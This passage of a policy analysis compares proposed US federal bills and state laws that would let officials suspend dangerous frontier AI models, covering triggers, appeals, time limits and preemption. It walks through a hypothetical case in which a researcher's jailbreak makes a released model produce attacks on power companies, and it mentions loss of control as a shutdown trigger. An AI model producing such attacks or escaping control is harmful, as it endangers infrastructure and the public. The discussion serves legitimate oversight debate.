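On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, but not the text. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties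 and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models".

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Over $100 million of computing, where the operator earns at least $500 million a year from the system | Frontier models; more duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier models; threshold not announced | Very large models, where the developer earns over $500 million or spends over $1 billion a year on AI |
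| **Trigger for stopping a model** | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred | No stopping power reported | "Serious and immediate danger" | Foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale |
| **Who decides** | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | – | Not announced | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
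| **Time limit** | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None | – | Not announced | Not reported |
| **Reasons given** | To the developer and Congress; the public sees final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress | – | Not announced | Commerce must make its case in court |
| **Appeal** | Hearing in the department; court after a final order | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | – | "Due process" promised, without details | A judge decides first |
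| **Effect on state law** | Blocks new duties in three areas; revision would spare stronger state laws | No general block | Three-year block | Stronger state laws survive | Overrides some state laws |
| **Status, December 2026** | In committee; revised text unpublished | Introduced 23 July | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act | Outline only | Private draft |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

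The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains the most detailed stopping power of any of these proposals. An emergency order would work in four stages:

1. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
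2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order, and show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
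4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Anthropic would have had much more information under this procedure than it got in June, because the order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. But a provisional order could have covered the whole 18-day suspension of Fable 5, and courts could not hear an ordinary challenge to it until a final order followed. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, courts might never hear the challenge. The hearing would not make up for this, because the Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

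The bill does let courts hear claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. But a developer who accused officials of punishing it for its public statements would be challenging their motive rather than the law, so it might also have to wait for a court to hear its claim. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a serious omission.

The Secretary could also restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons". An order could therefore reproduce the June arrangement, in which approved American institutions kept access to a model and foreigners lost it. Unlike the June letter, an order could also stop a developer from using the model internally, which would matter for break-ins during testing.

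The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed for that reason without following it. But in June Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. Officials could argue that this is a different reason and keep using export controls. The Center for American Progress's proposal would cover those controls too, because its conditions apply whatever authority officials use.

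Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could find the same flaws, might or might not work in a hearing under the bill. The definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons assistance that "is not publicly available", which seems to help a developer whose competitors already sell the same ability. However, a separate exclusion for information that is already public counts only sources other than foundation models (the general-purpose models that the bill regulates), apparently because the drafters didn't want developers to defend one model by pointing to another.

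The Secretary's information could come partly from private auditors. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill protects these organisations from almost all lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed. This protection may attract more of them into a new industry, but it also weakens their incentive to be thorough, and the threat of losing their licence would have to make up for that.

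### Can a state block a release?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting:

- California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defines as outcomes that could lead to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
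- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These accounts mention no power to block a release. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for that power on 18 November, which suggests that the state doesn't have it. His recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build new AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He also wants to require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to act on these proposals.

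A California shutdown order could have national effects because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. If a developer had to stop running a model on its own servers, customers in Texas could lose access too. Companies would probably argue that one state can't control commerce in the others.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced might not prevent this. Its section on state law blocks new state duties in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That would cover a rule requiring developers to obtain an auditor's certificate before release, but the section doesn't mention emergency shutdowns. Trahan's revision would leave even more to the states, since it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is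 more protective. The answer isn't obvious for a shutdown power, because a state that acts too quickly could take a useful defensive tool away from hospitals.

### A jailbreak three days after launch

Suppose a large developer releases a model, and three days later an outside researcher shows that a jailbreak makes it produce complete attacks on power companies. Nobody has used the jailbreak yet. The developer could withdraw the model or tighten its filters within hours under any of these designs. The designs differ in what happens if the developer refuses to act, or if officials don't trust the fix.

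Under present law, the Commerce Department could send another "is informed" letter the same day. The department would claim power only over foreign users, but the letter could again cause a shutdown for all users. The developer would have no fixed date for a hearing or for the end of the restriction, and only a limited right to challenge the letter in court. The federal review would help little because it takes place before release.

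Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the Secretary could also act on day 3, without notice if he explained the urgency. If the developer requested a hearing at once, it would get a decision by day 33. It might get the order lifted sooner by repairing the filter and applying to the Secretary, who must answer within 14 days. It could contest the evidence, the size of the possible harm and whether the danger is imminent. A researcher's demonstration that a model can attack a power company might satisfy the $1 billion threshold, but the minor, previously known flaws that Anthropic described in June almost certainly would not.

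**AI Kill Switch Act.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown only after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Structured testing doesn't count, so the researcher's demonstration would not be enough, and the Secretary would probably have to wait. If criminals then used the jailbreak, lawyers could still dispute whether a model that obeys a criminal counts as a loss of control. After an order, the developer would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary and would get an answer within five days, with silence counting as a refusal. The developer could go to an appeals court straight away, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the shutdown would have no expiry date.

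**Anthropic's draft** would give an outside evaluator that identified the danger 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department would then have to convince a judge before the model was taken offline. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day when the evidence is clear, so the delay could be short. The developer could contest the government's evidence before losing its product, but if the government was right, attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime.

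**Disclosure and audit laws.** Under the Great American AI Act and current state laws, the developer might have to report the problem, but no official would gain a new power to take the model down. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency action, though its sponsors' announcement does not specify the official or the deadline.

Prior approval of the kind Hawley and Blumenthal proposed would not by itself solve this case. The model might have passed every test before launch, and the government would still need a way to suspend it when someone found a problem the testers had missed.
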